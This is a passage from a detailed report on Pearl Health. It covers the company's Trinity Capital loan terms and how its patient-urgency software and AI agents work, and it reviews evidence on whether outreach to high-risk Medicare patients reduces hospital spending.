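These totals leave out the warrants and any fees. Trinity recorded a combined cost of $18.44 million for the loan and warrants. That is $60,000 less than Pearl owes, probably because of an upfront fee. Counting that fee, the end-of-term payment and the initial value of the warrants, borrowing the $18.5 million costs Pearl about 12.7% a year. Trinity's listed rates also exclude commitment fees, which lenders often charge on money a borrower hasn't yet drawn.

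Interest of $7.2 million a year would equal 0.2% of the $3.6 billion in care spending that Pearl manages, but Pearl must pay it from its own share of the savings. Under the 2026 discount, a Global ACO would have to spend 3.7% less than its benchmark to gain 0.2%, even with a perfect quality score, and it would then have to share that gain with its practices. The interest would equal almost a quarter of Dealroom's estimate of Pearl's 2023 revenue, though probably a smaller share of its revenue now.

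The cost of patients' care is still a much larger risk to Pearl than the interest. A 1% overrun across all the spending Pearl manages would cost five times a year's interest on the full facility, before practices and CMS bore their share. A year of high medical costs would also reduce the income Pearl needs to pay its lender.

### How much of the $60 million Pearl has borrowed

The $18.5 million is only the part of the loan on Trinity's own books, or 31% of the announced facility. According to footnotes to Pearl's entry, two related funds hold further portions of the loan and the warrants. One is Eagle Point Trinity Senior Secured Lending Company, a credit fund that buys loans Trinity has arranged. The other is Trinity Capital SBIC LP, a small business investment company that Trinity set up and a Trinity subsidiary manages. The US Small Business Administration licenses such funds to finance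 smaller firms.

The schedule doesn't give the size of either fund's portion, but both add to Trinity's. Pearl had therefore borrowed more than $18.5 million by June 30, the warrants it issued cover more than 1,029,339 shares, and its yearly interest was more than the $2.22 million due on Trinity's part.

Trinity uses a footnote to mark investments for which it has promised money that the borrower hasn't yet received. Pearl's entry doesn't have that footnote, which suggests that Trinity itself had no such commitment to Pearl at the end of June. The remaining $41.5 million could include the two funds' portions, money from other lenders, and later loans that Pearl can get only if it meets certain conditions. Pearl described Trinity as leading the facility, so there may be other lenders.

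Trinity often lends in stages. It lent b.Well Connected Health, another healthcare technology company, $5.7 million in April 2025, then $2.28 million in October and again in May 2026. Paytient Technologies borrowed $8.1 million twice, and Trinity received a second set of warrants with the second loan. If Pearl's facility works similarly, further borrowing could give its lenders more warrants as well as more interest.

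The footnotes also show that Trinity has pledged Pearl's loan as collateral for its own borrowing from KeyBank. So Trinity is lending partly with borrowed money, though the pledge doesn't change what Pearl owes.

These figures come from Trinity's third-quarter results, published on November 4, about a week before Pearl's announcement. Pearl may have drawn more since.

### How the rate compares

Trinity had loans to seven healthcare technology companies on June 30. The table leaves out WorkWell Prevention & Care, which owes only $500,000 and which Trinity controls. The last column adds the end-of-term payment, spread over the life of each company's first loan, but omits fees and warrants. Lightning Step's rate uses SOFR, which is lower than prime and is based on overnight loans backed by US Treasury securities.

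| Borrower | Amount owed to Trinity | Interest formula | Rate on June 30 | End-of-term payment | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Health | $18.5 million | Prime + 5.3%, floor 12.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% | 12.3% |
| b.Well Connected Health | $10.3 million | Prime + 4.3%, floor 11.8% | 11.8% | 3.0% | 12.3% |
| Unmind | $19.5 million | Prime + 3.8%, floor 11.3% | 11.3% | 3.0% | 11.9% |
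| PurpleLab | $21.5 million | Prime + 4.5%, floor 11.5% | 11.5% | 2.0% | 11.8% |
| Paytient Technologies | $16.3 million | Prime + 3.8%, floor 10.8% | 10.8% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| Lightning Step Technologies | $18.0 million | SOFR + 7.1% | 10.8% | None | 10.8% |

Pearl pays the highest interest rate of the six, although b.Well's larger end-of-term payment brings b.Well's total cost to about the same level. The gap is wider in the margin over prime, where Trinity charges Pearl 5.3 points, compared with 3.8 to 4.5 for the other four companies whose loans use that benchmark. The interest rates are closer together because the loans to b.Well, Unmind and Paytient date from 2025, when prime was higher, and their floors now keep their rates above what the formulas would give.

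A loan from the same month gives a similar result. Elucent Medical, a medical device company, borrowed $28.2 million on June 30 at prime plus 4.0%, with a floor of 10.8% and an end-of-term payment of 3.5%. The loan costs about 11.4% a year, almost a percentage point less than Pearl's. But Trinity charges some borrowers more. Angel Studios, a film and television company, pays prime plus 6.0%, with a floor of 13.5%.

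Trinity doesn't publish its reasons for any of these rates. Pearl's exposure to losses on patients' care could explain part of the higher margin on its loan, since an unlucky year could weaken its ability to pay. Differences in collateral, warrants and the borrowers' finances could also matter.

On September 30, Trinity Capital (2026) priced $350 million of its own notes at 7.50%, 4.5 points below the rate it charges Pearl. That difference has to cover Trinity's running costs, its losses on failed loans and its profit. In the first half of 2026, Trinity wrote its $11.4 million investment in Nomad Health down to zero.

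Trinity can survive such losses because it spreads its money across many investments. Trinity Capital (2026) reported funding $619 million of investments in the second quarter, and the $18.5 million for Pearl is about 3% of that. Pearl makes up less than 1% of the $2.7 billion portfolio, so Trinity can make a loan like this without being nearly certain that the borrower will succeed.

### What investors' interest shows

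Debt made up 45% of Strive Health's 2025 financing, a somewhat smaller share than in Pearl's. Aledade's credit facility is more than eight times the size of Pearl's. Together with Honest Health's round, these deals show that investors will finance companies whose income depends on lower medical spending. They don't show whether Pearl borrowed on good terms, because a large facility can be cheap or expensive.

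Investors have been just as willing to finance health companies that make money in other ways. Two weeks after Pearl's announcement, Candid Health raised $120 million for software that automates medical billing (Pennic, 2026, *Candid Health Secures $120M to Expand Autonomous Revenue Cycle Management Platform*). Candid helps providers collect payment for care they have delivered, while Pearl earns money when patients need less of the most expensive care. In October, Andreessen Horowitz backed General Medicine, an online marketplace where patients compare prices and buy care, in a $120 million round (Landi, 2026, *General Medicine banks $120M backed by a16z, Eli Lilly and Mercy Health*). Investors were funding health technology broadly when Pearl raised its money, so its financing is weak evidence that they favor its particular approach.

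The deal provides some evidence about Pearl's finances. Investors and lenders normally examine a private company's accounts before committing this much money, and Trinity must have thought repayment likely enough to lend at 12%. Pearl's reported profit in 2025 would have helped persuade them. AlleyWatch says few value-based care companies of similar size have become profitable, but it doesn't name the companies it compared.

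The financing is much weaker evidence about whether the software keeps patients healthier. Trinity gets its money back if Pearl has enough cash, whatever the source. Pearl's income could grow because it signs up more practices, CMS sets a generous benchmark, or its patients' recorded diagnoses raise their expected costs. Shareholders could profit from any of these too, or from selling their shares to someone who expects more growth. Andreessen Horowitz also had an earlier investment to protect, a reason to keep funding Pearl that a new investor would not have had.

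## What Pearl's software does

Pearl's software sorts each practice's Medicare patients by how soon someone should contact them, and gives a reason and a suggested next step for each. The aim is to reach patients before they need hospital care.

### One patient's path through the system

Pearl Health's 2023 white paper on how the ranking works, *Signal-Action Framework & Urgency Score*, includes a sample patient named Jenny Smith, who is 70 and left Mercy Hospital three days earlier.

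Pearl can learn about her stay from an admission, discharge and transfer (ADT) alert, which the hospital may send when she leaves. It can also learn from the claim the hospital later sends to Medicare, which lists her diagnoses and procedures. Pearl Health's *AI-powered insights to identify high urgency patients* lists both as sources, along with practices' electronic health records. Pearl Health's *ADT Alerts* (2022), which introduced the alerts, explained that many practices never hear that a patient has been in hospital.

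The software then has to match the alert to the right Jenny Smith. Such systems usually compare names, birth dates and insurance numbers, but the white paper doesn't cover this step.

Next, Pearl calculates an urgency score. The 2023 version is a formula that Pearl's staff wrote, not a model trained on data. It divides the days since the patient's last visit by the recommended number of days between visits, then squares the result. If Jenny should come in every 90 days, she scores 0.25 after 45 days and 1 after 90. A score of 1 or more turns her marker red.

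Pearl multiplies the score by a severity figure based on the patient's Medicare risk score, but only if that figure is above 1. A patient with a severity of 2 would turn red after about 64 days instead of 90. A hospital stay or emergency visit adds 1 if nobody has contacted the patient since, so Jenny turns red immediately.

Payment also affects the order. Pearl raised the scores of discharged patients whose follow-up counts toward a Medicare quality measure or qualifies for a separate Medicare fee.

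Under Pearl's rules, patients who haven't had a visit for a year should score at least 1, but when Pearl checked in September 2023, the lowest score in that group was 0.04. The white paper doesn't explain why. Such cases were uncommon, since three-quarters of the group scored above 1.9. Among patients with a visit in the past year, three-quarters scored below 0.64, so the formula kept most of them off the urgent list.

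Pearl Health's *How does the Pearl Platform work?*, an undated help page, describes four categories: Do Now, Do Next, Awareness and Nothing Pending. It defines urgency as the expected benefit of acting, whereas the 2023 formula mostly measured time since the last visit. Pearl may have changed the calculation, but the page doesn't give a new formula.

For Jenny, the list suggests a call about her hospital stay, a follow-up visit by a set date and an annual wellness visit (Medicare's yearly prevention appointment). Kopko's *Powering the Value-Based Future of Primary Care* shows a similar alert for a 79-year-old with asthma and poorly controlled diabetes. The alert gives those conditions as the reason and suggests contacting her within 14 days.

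Practice staff usually call the patient, but Pearl's staff sometimes do. Pearl Health's *Year in Review* (2026) describes a Pearl care manager who phoned an 80-year-old within a day of her discharge to go over her medications. Some of Pearl's results may therefore come from its care staff as well as its software.

Finally, someone marks the action as completed or dismissed. Both lower the patient's urgency score, so a lower score doesn't prove anyone helped her. If Jenny comes in, the practice's claim would normally confirm the visit later, though Pearl hasn't described how it checks this.

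Pearl counted 163,546 actions in 2025, about as many as in the platform's first three years combined. Practices scheduled 18,665 post-discharge visits and 15,989 annual wellness visits, which together made up about a fifth of the total. Pearl didn't break down the rest or report how many patients attended.

Pearl Health's *Reflections & Renewal* reports about 24,000 wellness visits and more than 5,000 post-discharge visits for 2024. From 2024 to 2025, scheduled wellness visits fell by a third while Pearl's network grew, and post-discharge visits more than tripled. Pearl may have changed how it counts wellness visits, since the 2025 figure covers only "newly scheduled" ones. Practices can also book visits without using the platform.

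### The alerts Pearl has added since 2022

Pearl calls its alerts clinical signals. Some follow a fixed rule, such as flagging every patient who leaves the hospital, while others use machine learning to predict what will happen to a patient.

| Alert | Introduced | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission or discharge | October 2022 | Passes on messages from hospitals |
| Preventable emergency visit | July 2023 | Predicts visits over the next three months |
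| Unplanned hospital admission | 2022–2023 | Predicts admissions among patients with several chronic conditions |
| Chronic care management | 2024 | Finds patients who may benefit from regular support between visits |
| Medicare's GUIDE dementia program | 2024 | Finds patients who may be eligible |
| Medication adherence | By 2025 | Pearl gives no details |

Pearl developed its emergency visit model from its own data. It reported in *Predicting and Preventing Future ED Visits* (2023) that nearly a third of its patients' emergency department use was preventable. The company expected doctors to have the most effect on visits caused by poorly managed chronic illness.

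According to Arakali's *Potential Preventable Emergency Department (ED) Risk Alerts*, the model uses patients' past use of care, chronic conditions, risk scores and frailty. Pearl sends these alerts at the start of each month. It recommends contacting the patient within two days and arranging an appointment or discussion within 7 to 14 days. If a patient's health worsens just after the alerts go out, this alert might not come for weeks, although a hospital visit would trigger a separate one.

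### Performance Intelligence and Care Orchestration

Performance Intelligence is for people who oversee large groups of patients. A manager could ask in plain English which practices had the most readmissions last quarter, or which patients account for a rise in spending. Kopko told Fierce Healthcare that the tool will combine a question-and-answer interface with a "reasoning engine", a term he didn't explain.

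Tools like this usually use a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to turn a user's question into a database search and write up the result. Pearl probably does something similar, but it hasn't published the design.

Care Orchestration would take over some of the work that follows an alert. It uses AI agents, programs that can carry out several steps without a person directing each one. An agent might text Jenny, offer appointment times, book one and record it. If she mentioned chest pain, it should pass her to a nurse. Pearl hasn't published the sequence its agents follow, so this example is based on how such systems usually work.

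In its July 2026 announcement, Pearl Health promised "continued expansion" of Performance Intelligence and further development of the Care Orchestration agents. Duque also told AlleyWatch what Performance Intelligence "will give" care teams, and the future tense suggests that much of the product was still to come.

Parts of both products existed earlier. Pearl tested text messages for scheduling wellness and post-discharge visits in 2024. It showed a "virtual performance analyst" in a November 2025 post on automation (Pearl Health, 2025). Kopko told Chowdhry that the platform already used large language models and agents. Pearl doesn't appear to have announced a full launch of either product since July, and its public statements don't make clear which parts customers can use now.

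### Why Pearl chose these tasks

Pearl looks for tasks that are repetitive, high-volume and governed by rules. Annual wellness visits fit well because a patient's last visit date largely determines when the next one is due. Pearl's practices have more than 250,000 patients, so they could have that many visits to schedule every year.

These visits also affect Pearl's income. Because alignment depends on primary care claims, a wellness visit can help keep the patient with Pearl. It also gives the doctor a chance to record diagnoses, which can raise the benchmark. Pearl's help page lists "benchmark accuracy" and "risk coding" among the purposes of this group of alerts, and some wellness visit alerts suggest reviewing the patient's diagnosis codes.

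Follow-up after discharge has a clear trigger and a short deadline. Timely follow-up and readmissions are quality measures in ACO REACH, so they affect the quality withhold. Pearl estimated in its white paper that better follow-up could save $3,000 per discharge over 90 days, but didn't explain how it reached that figure.

Outreach to patients with several chronic conditions can affect another quality measure, unplanned admissions. Pearl Health's *Managing Unplanned Admissions for Patients with Multiple Chronic Conditions* describes preventing them as key to success in ACO REACH. Calls to these patients are harder to automate than scheduling because a patient may raise a medical problem that needs a clinician's judgment.

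### Late data and wrong alerts

Claims can arrive long after the care they describe. If Jenny saw another doctor last week, Pearl might not know about the visit or any new diagnosis.

Hospital alerts arrive faster than claims but are incomplete. Pearl Health's *Enhancing Post-Discharge Care* (2026) says the alerts often lack a timely diagnosis and that coverage varies by hospital and region. If no alert arrives, Pearl may learn of a stay only from the claim, after the best time to follow up has passed.

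Pearl built a model to fill in the missing diagnoses and estimate how ill a discharged patient is likely to be. It uses Clinical BERT, a public language model from 2019, to turn diagnosis and procedure codes into numbers, so that similar conditions get similar numbers. For example, Medicare's list for urgent follow-up includes an abnormally fast heartbeat but not an abnormally slow one, even though the same patient can have both. A rule based on the list could miss someone whose record mentions only the slow heartbeat, while Pearl's model can group the two conditions.

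Pearl tested this model on old records with known outcomes and found it four times as good as hospital alerts alone at identifying patients who needed immediate follow-up, with no increase in false positives. Pearl didn't publish the underlying counts, so it's unclear what share of these patients the model found. It would be 20% if the alerts alone found 5%, or 80% if they found 20%.

The white paper reports that the emergency visit model performed 30–40% better than a common rule that flags patients with several recent emergency visits, but it doesn't define "better" either. The model might correctly flag more patients, raise fewer false alarms, or both. Neither document gives the share of alerts that prove correct, which a practice would need to judge how much staff time false alerts would waste.

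The severity figure can introduce another error because it is based on recorded diagnoses. A patient whose heart failure no doctor has recorded will look healthier than she is. Patients who have trouble seeing a doctor are more likely to have unrecorded conditions, which is one way bias can enter risk models.

### Misread records and unanswered messages

A large language model could make different mistakes, such as missing the word "no" in "no sign of heart failure" or copying an old medication dose into a new summary. In Performance Intelligence, it could search the wrong dates and return a believable but incorrect cost. Showing the source record or the search behind an answer would help users catch these errors. Pearl promises transparency in general terms but hasn't published an error rate for its language models.

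A correct alert doesn't help if staff can't reach the patient. They would normally try again or contact a relative. If they dismiss the alert after several failed calls, the patient's urgency in the software falls even though her health hasn't changed. Pearl hasn't published how often practices reach the patients it flags.

Text messages may reach some of these patients. *Between Visits* (2026), a webinar Pearl Health held with the texting firm Generated Health, reported similar reply rates for patients over and under 65 at five health systems. The summary doesn't give the rates, so it's unclear how often either group replied.

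Generated Health's texting assistant, Flo, sends only messages that people wrote in advance and clinicians reviewed. It uses AI to interpret the replies and passes anything outside its instructions to staff. Because the messages are prewritten, the AI can't invent medical advice, but it can still misunderstand a reply. The webinar summary doesn't indicate whether Pearl uses Flo.

For every 1,000 active patients, Flo passes 20 to 80 cases to staff each week, of which 8 to 10 are typically high priority. If a tenth of Pearl's patients used a similar tool, practices would have 500 to 2,000 cases a week to review.

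### What Pearl discloses about models, oversight and privacy

Pearl names Clinical BERT but not the large language models in its product. It reports that its engineers use Anthropic's Claude Code to write software and accept 96% of the tool's suggestions, but this doesn't show which model handles patient information or how accurately it does so.

Pearl tells users on its help page to apply their clinical judgment to each suggestion, and says it leaves clinical decisions to providers. In its 2025 post on automation, the company said clinicians should be able to see, understand and intervene in automated processes. It also expects its software to move from suggesting actions to carrying them out, with human oversight.

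Pearl hasn't specified which actions an agent can take before a person approves them, or how quickly someone must respond when an agent escalates an issue. These details will matter more as the agents do more, because a clinician can ignore a poor suggestion but may not see a poor message until a patient has received it.

According to the white paper, Pearl trained its research models on four years of claims and left out patients who had opted out of data sharing. Pearl doesn't explain in its product descriptions whether an outside AI company processes patients' records or, if one does, whether it could keep them or train on them.

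### Federal rules for this kind of software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices, depending on what each part of the software does. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes two types that resemble Pearl's. One is administrative software, which includes software for scheduling, managing population health and predicting future use of care from past claims. The other gives health professionals recommendations and lets them independently review the basis, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

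Much of Pearl's ranking and scheduling appears to fit the administrative exclusion. The reasons Pearl gives with each alert could help its software qualify for the exclusion for recommendations. But Pearl's discharge model draws on more than 100 factors, and a doctor would struggle to check a prediction based on that many. That exclusion also covers only software for health professionals, so an agent that gave medical advice directly to patients would not qualify.

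HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies when Pearl handles identifiable patient records for a practice. Pearl and the practice must have a written contract that limits how Pearl uses the records, and Pearl must protect them and report breaches. An AI supplier that handles the records for Pearl must accept similar obligations.

In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which covers automated calls. Calling patients with an AI voice agent generally requires their prior consent, with some exceptions for health care calls.

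A 2024 civil rights rule under the Affordable Care Act also places duties on medical practices and other providers that receive federal funding. They must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use traits such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The rule is relevant to Pearl's practices because Pearl's models use Medicare risk scores, which depend partly on age.

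## Whether finding high-risk patients early lowers spending

An early alert saves money only if the model identifies patients who are heading for expensive care, someone can change what happens to them, and the avoided care would have cost more than the outreach. There is much stronger evidence that models can predict which patients will need expensive care than that programs can prevent it, and few studies count the full cost of those programs.

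### A break-even calculation

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would otherwise have a hospital stay costing $15,000. Outreach costs $200 per flagged patient, or $200,000 in total. Preventing 10% of the stays saves $450,000, while preventing 3% saves only $135,000, less than the cost of outreach. The program breaks even when it prevents about 4.4% of the stays, or 13 to 14. The table also shows what happens with a weaker model and with cheaper outreach.

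| | Outreach cost | Stays prevented | Hospital savings | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 stays expected, 10% prevented | $200,000 | 30 | $450,000 | +$250,000 |
| 300 stays expected, 3% prevented | $200,000 | 9 | $135,000 | −$65,000 |
| Weaker model: 100 stays expected, 10% prevented | $200,000 | 10 | $150,000 | −$50,000 |
| Outreach at $50 per patient: 300 stays expected, 3% prevented | $50,000 | 9 | $135,000 | +$85,000 |

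With the weaker model, staff spend most of their time on patients who wouldn't have gone into hospital anyway. AI agents are meant to make outreach cheaper, which can make a small effect worthwhile, but outreach still won't save money if it doesn't prevent any hospital stays.

An ACO that pays for the outreach but keeps only half of the savings would have to prevent more of the stays to break even, almost 9%. In the best case above, it would receive $225,000, which is $25,000 more than it spent.

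Effects of this size are hard to detect because chance alone would typically move the number of stays by about 14 in either direction, as much as the break-even effect. A trial would need about 3,500 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall from 30% to 27%, so a single practice can't tell from its own results whether its outreach covers its cost.

### Predicting cost and predicting need

Models can predict costs reasonably well, but the costliest patients aren't always the sickest or the easiest to help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial model that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for extra care. Optum, a health services company, sold the model, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*.

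The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The model did not use race, and it predicted each patient's total cost for the following year with about the same accuracy for both groups. At the score that qualified patients for the program automatically, however, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had more trouble getting care. Because the model scored patients by predicted cost, it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. Giving equally sick patients the same score would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

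Obermeyer and colleagues then trained models on other targets. The 3% of patients ranked highest by a model of total cost accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The top 3% under a model trained to predict avoidable costs accounted for 21.5%, and 21.0% of them were Black, compared with 14.1% under the total-cost model. Predicting avoidable costs was therefore fairer, and more useful for a company that earns money by preventing hospital stays. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

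Pearl's models predict emergency visits and unplanned admissions instead of total cost, which should help. But its 2023 urgency formula also gave extra weight to patients with high Medicare risk scores, which measure expected cost. Pearl doesn't appear to have published results by race.

*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) describes how UC Davis Health checked its own model by comparing predicted with actual emergency visits and unplanned admissions across race, gender and neighborhood.

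Federal oversight has become less certain. The 2024 civil rights rule on decision tools required compliance by May 2025, but *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025) warned that political uncertainty about enforcement was complicating long-term planning. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that the government had removed several online resources meant to help providers comply. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, the rule excludes patient scheduling tools, so it could cover Pearl's clinical alerts but not an agent that only books visits.

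Since January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its training data, validation and performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). On October 26, 2026, the federal health technology office finalized a rule that drops this requirement, as part of a package that Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) describes as a cut in compliance costs. Most of the rule takes effect in late December, 60 days after publication (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The requirement may never have applied to Pearl's platform, but practices that buy predictive tools will depend more on what vendors choose to disclose.

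### The Camden trial and regression to the mean

The Camden Coalition in New Jersey ran the best-known American program for patients who keep returning to the hospital. It used daily hospital data to find them, an approach called hotspotting. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers randomly assigned 800 hospitalized patients to the program or to usual care, and published the results in 2020. All had at least two chronic conditions and at least one other hospital stay in the previous six months.

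In this intensive program, nurses, social workers and community health workers made an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls per patient. They helped patients with medication, benefits and appointments, and went with them to see doctors.

Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the program's patients had returned to hospital, compared with 61.7% of the control group. The trial was large enough to rule out a reduction of more than about six percentage points, or a tenth of the control group's rate. A smaller benefit is possible, but a program with 28 contacts per patient would cost far more than the $200 in the illustration, so it would need a larger effect to pay for itself.

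Hospital admissions fell by a similar amount among patients in the program and patients in the control group, who got no help from it. The share of the program's patients admitted to hospital was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrollment than in the six months before, so without the control group the program would have looked very successful.

The cause is regression to the mean, in which people selected at an extreme tend to move back toward their usual level. A 74-year-old who breaks her hip might cost Medicare $50,000 this year and $10,000 next year, even if no program contacts her. A program that enrolls her just after the fracture will appear to have saved $40,000. Using an earlier starting point can even reverse the result. The share of Camden program patients admitted to hospital rose by 29 percentage points compared with the period 12 to 18 months before enrollment.

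The same error could affect Pearl because it flags patients when they are doing badly, such as in the days after a hospital stay. Their costs would tend to fall afterward even if nobody acted on the alerts.

A comparison group can show how much of an improvement would have happened anyway. *Effectiveness of Case Management for High-Frequency Outpatients and Long-Term Inpatients* (2025) studied South Koreans who spent most of the year in hospital. Time in hospital fell by 53.4 days a year for patients with case management and by 39.8 days for similar patients without it. The program's estimated effect was the difference of 13.6 days, about a quarter of the fall among patients with case management.

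Camden's defenders argue that the overall result hides a benefit for patients who took part. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* and found lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days among those more likely to engage with the program. This finding could help a program decide whom to enroll, but it is weaker evidence than the original comparison because the trial didn't randomly assign how much people engaged, and some of the researchers worked for the Coalition.

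The Camden trial doesn't show that every such program fails. Its researchers noted that in earlier randomized trials, published between 1994 and 2009, support after discharge cut readmissions among Medicare patients by 15% to 45%. Camden's patients were younger, had more complicated social problems and had used hospitals almost twice as much as the patients in most of those trials. Pearl's typical patient may be more like the patients in the earlier trials.

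### Choosing patients whom outreach can help

A phone call can do little for a patient on a ventilator, though she may rank first on a list of patients by risk of hospitalization. The call may do more for a lower-ranked patient who has just started insulin.

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that ranks patients by how much outreach is likely to help them. The study followed 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. In September 2024, some clinics switched to the new ranking while others continued to rank by risk. Only a fifth of the top-priority patients were the same under both methods.

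Over the next four months, patients at the clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patients per month than expected, a drop of about half, and their spending was $123 lower per person per month. Changing the order of a call list costs little, so even a much smaller effect would be valuable.

The size of the effect also raises doubt. Both groups of clinics offered the same services, and staff completed a contact with only 31% of patients. The estimated effect on those patients accounts for about 64 of the 92.4 avoided visits. The rest would have to come from patients without a completed contact, from chance or from other differences between the clinics. The clinics weren't chosen at random, and all but one of the authors work for Waymark, the company that ran the outreach. The patients' average age was 32, and the study excluded anyone who also had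 Medicare.

*Effective care management by next generation accountable care organizations* (2020), which is closer to Pearl's business, found that high-risk Medicare patients who took part in an ACO care program had 21% fewer admissions and 22% lower spending six months after finishing it. *On the Impact of Predictive Analytics–Driven Disease Management Interventions* (2022) also reported results favoring algorithm-driven outreach, in a matched comparison of Medicare Advantage members with heart failure.

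More recently, *Acute‐Care Utilization and Cost Offsets Associated With Language‐Concordant, Pharmacist‐Integrated Care Management* (2026) covered a program at four clinics serving low-income patients. Hospital admissions were about half the expected number over 60 days, with a net saving of $6,421 per patient. The researchers used statistical weighting to make the comparison group resemble the participants, but they couldn't rule out remaining differences. People who join a program may be more motivated or have more help at home, which could itself lower their hospital use.

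Results also vary by condition. *The effect of psychosocial and healthcare interventions on reducing hospitalization* (2026), a review of dementia research, lists eight studies in which case management did not significantly change admissions, although a few others found fewer emergency visits or admissions. *Hotspotters Project* (2025) describes a stronger test of support for patients like Camden's, a planned Dutch trial that will introduce a year-long care program to groups of patients in random order.

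### Calls after a hospital stay

The best recent evidence for one of Pearl's main tasks is *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* (Du, Anada and colleagues, 2026), a study of 7,091 patients from 12 hospitals in British Columbia, Canada. The patients' average age was 68. Each day, staff randomly chose up to 70 recently discharged patients to get a nurse's call about 48 hours after discharge, and the others received usual care. On quiet days everyone got a call, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

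Nurses completed calls with only 45% of the patients assigned to receive one. Among all assigned patients, including those the nurses couldn't reach, emergency visits were 28% lower over the next 7 days and 12% lower over 30 days. In 40% of completed calls, nurses found a problem such as a misunderstood instruction or missing follow-up care.

Readmissions were 6% lower over 30 days, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A real 6% reduction would cover the cost of the outreach in the break-even illustration. The reduction in emergency visits is more certain, but an emergency visit usually costs much less than a hospital stay.

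These results make Pearl's estimate of $3,000 in savings per discharge over 90 days look optimistic. If the savings came entirely from avoiding stays that cost $15,000 each, Pearl would have to prevent one stay for every five patients discharged. The Canadian trial found no reduction close to that size over 30 days.

None of these trials tested annual wellness visits. The visits' effects can't be inferred from those of calls after discharge, because most people who come for a wellness visit aren't in immediate danger of a hospital stay. A visit might catch an illness early, but it also costs money and can lead to more tests. Comparing patients who attend with those who don't would be misleading, since those who attend may already be healthier.

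### Automated calls and AI agents

AI agents could make outreach cheap enough to be worthwhile even if its effects are small. So far, studies have mostly measured whether patients answer, attend or report information, and few have tested whether they stay out of hospital.

*Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Sydney in which patients with this heart rhythm disorder received seven automated contacts over six months after hospital care. The trial found no significant difference in quality of life, emergency visits or hospital stays. It enrolled only 103 of the planned 385 patients, with 21 in the control group, so it could easily have missed a benefit. Partway through, another company bought the technology supplier, and the researchers had to replace the remaining calls with online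 surveys.

That system, from 2021, followed a decision tree. Newer agents use large language models and can converse more naturally. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025) argue in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* that these agents could extend clinicians' reach but still need rigorous validation.

Simple automation can work when the task is narrow. *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments* describes a randomized trial at the University of Pennsylvania that added automated calls to text reminders for patients likely to miss a visit. The results imply 19 more completed appointments per 1,000 slots. The university's health system then adopted the calls, and the improvement lasted through six months of follow-up. The gain is small but probably worthwhile because each call costs little.

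*AI Aids Seniors In Reading, Reporting Blood Pressure At Home* reports that an AI voice agent reached 85% of the older patients it called for blood pressure readings. Of those reached, 67% completed the call, and each reading cost 88.7% less than one collected by a nurse. Blood pressure control also improved. AONL's *Advocate Health uses AI-outreach tool for patients missing follow-up appointments* describes a similar project that contacted 15,000 patients and received positive survey responses. Neither result shows how many hospital stays the calls prevented.

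AI can also be very good at identifying patients who need attention. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), an agent that reviewed readings from patients' home monitors detected 97.5% of emergencies, compared with 60.0% for clinicians. The effect on hospital stays and deaths is still unknown. The researchers plan to study it by comparing monitored patients with earlier patients, a weaker design than random assignment because care can change over time.

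### Whether newer programs can do better

Companies such as Pearl can argue that older programs failed because they acted late, had poor data or called the wrong patients. The evidence supports parts of this argument.

Better timing probably helps. The Canadian nurses called within about two days and reduced emergency visits. *Harnessing conversational generative artificial intelligence and natural language processing* (2026) describes two cancer screening trials in Catalonia. In one, text reminders to people who had already requested a test kit raised the share returning it from 53.7% to 64.2%. In the other, texting everyone who hadn't responded to the original invitation had no benefit, and researchers stopped the trial early.

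Better data is a less convincing answer, because Camden's staff already received daily hospital records. Even so, only 28% of their patients got both a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven. Some patients had no phone or stable home, and many doctors had no free appointments. An AI agent could call every patient on the day they leave hospital, but that wouldn't give doctors more free appointments.

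Targeting has the most room to improve. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that predicting avoidable costs finds more of them, and Sheth and colleagues' results suggest that predicting benefit works even better. Pearl's 2023 urgency formula predicted neither avoidable costs nor benefit. Better targeting could plausibly lower total spending, but this is unproven because no randomized trial has compared these approaches in Medicare patients.

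### Pearl's own comparison

No independent researchers appear to have published a controlled study of Pearl's platform. Pearl Health's own *Outperforming the National Trend* (2026) compares changes among the company's patients with changes in a national group of Traditional Medicare patients. It covers two sets of practices, one that started in 2023 and one that started in 2024.

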